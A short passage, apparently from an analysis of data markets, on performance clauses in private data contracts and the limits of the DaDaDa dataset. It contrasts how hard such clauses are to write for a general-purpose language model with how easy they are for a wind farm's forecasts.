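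Private contracts could also contain performance clauses. Buyers and sellers settle the terms of more than a quarter of the DaDaDa products privately, and the dataset does not cover licences that AI developers negotiate directly with publishers and other owners of training data. Such a clause would be much harder to write for a general-purpose language model, which has no single task to score, than for a wind farm, whose operator can compare two forecasts with the metered output every hour and price the difference.
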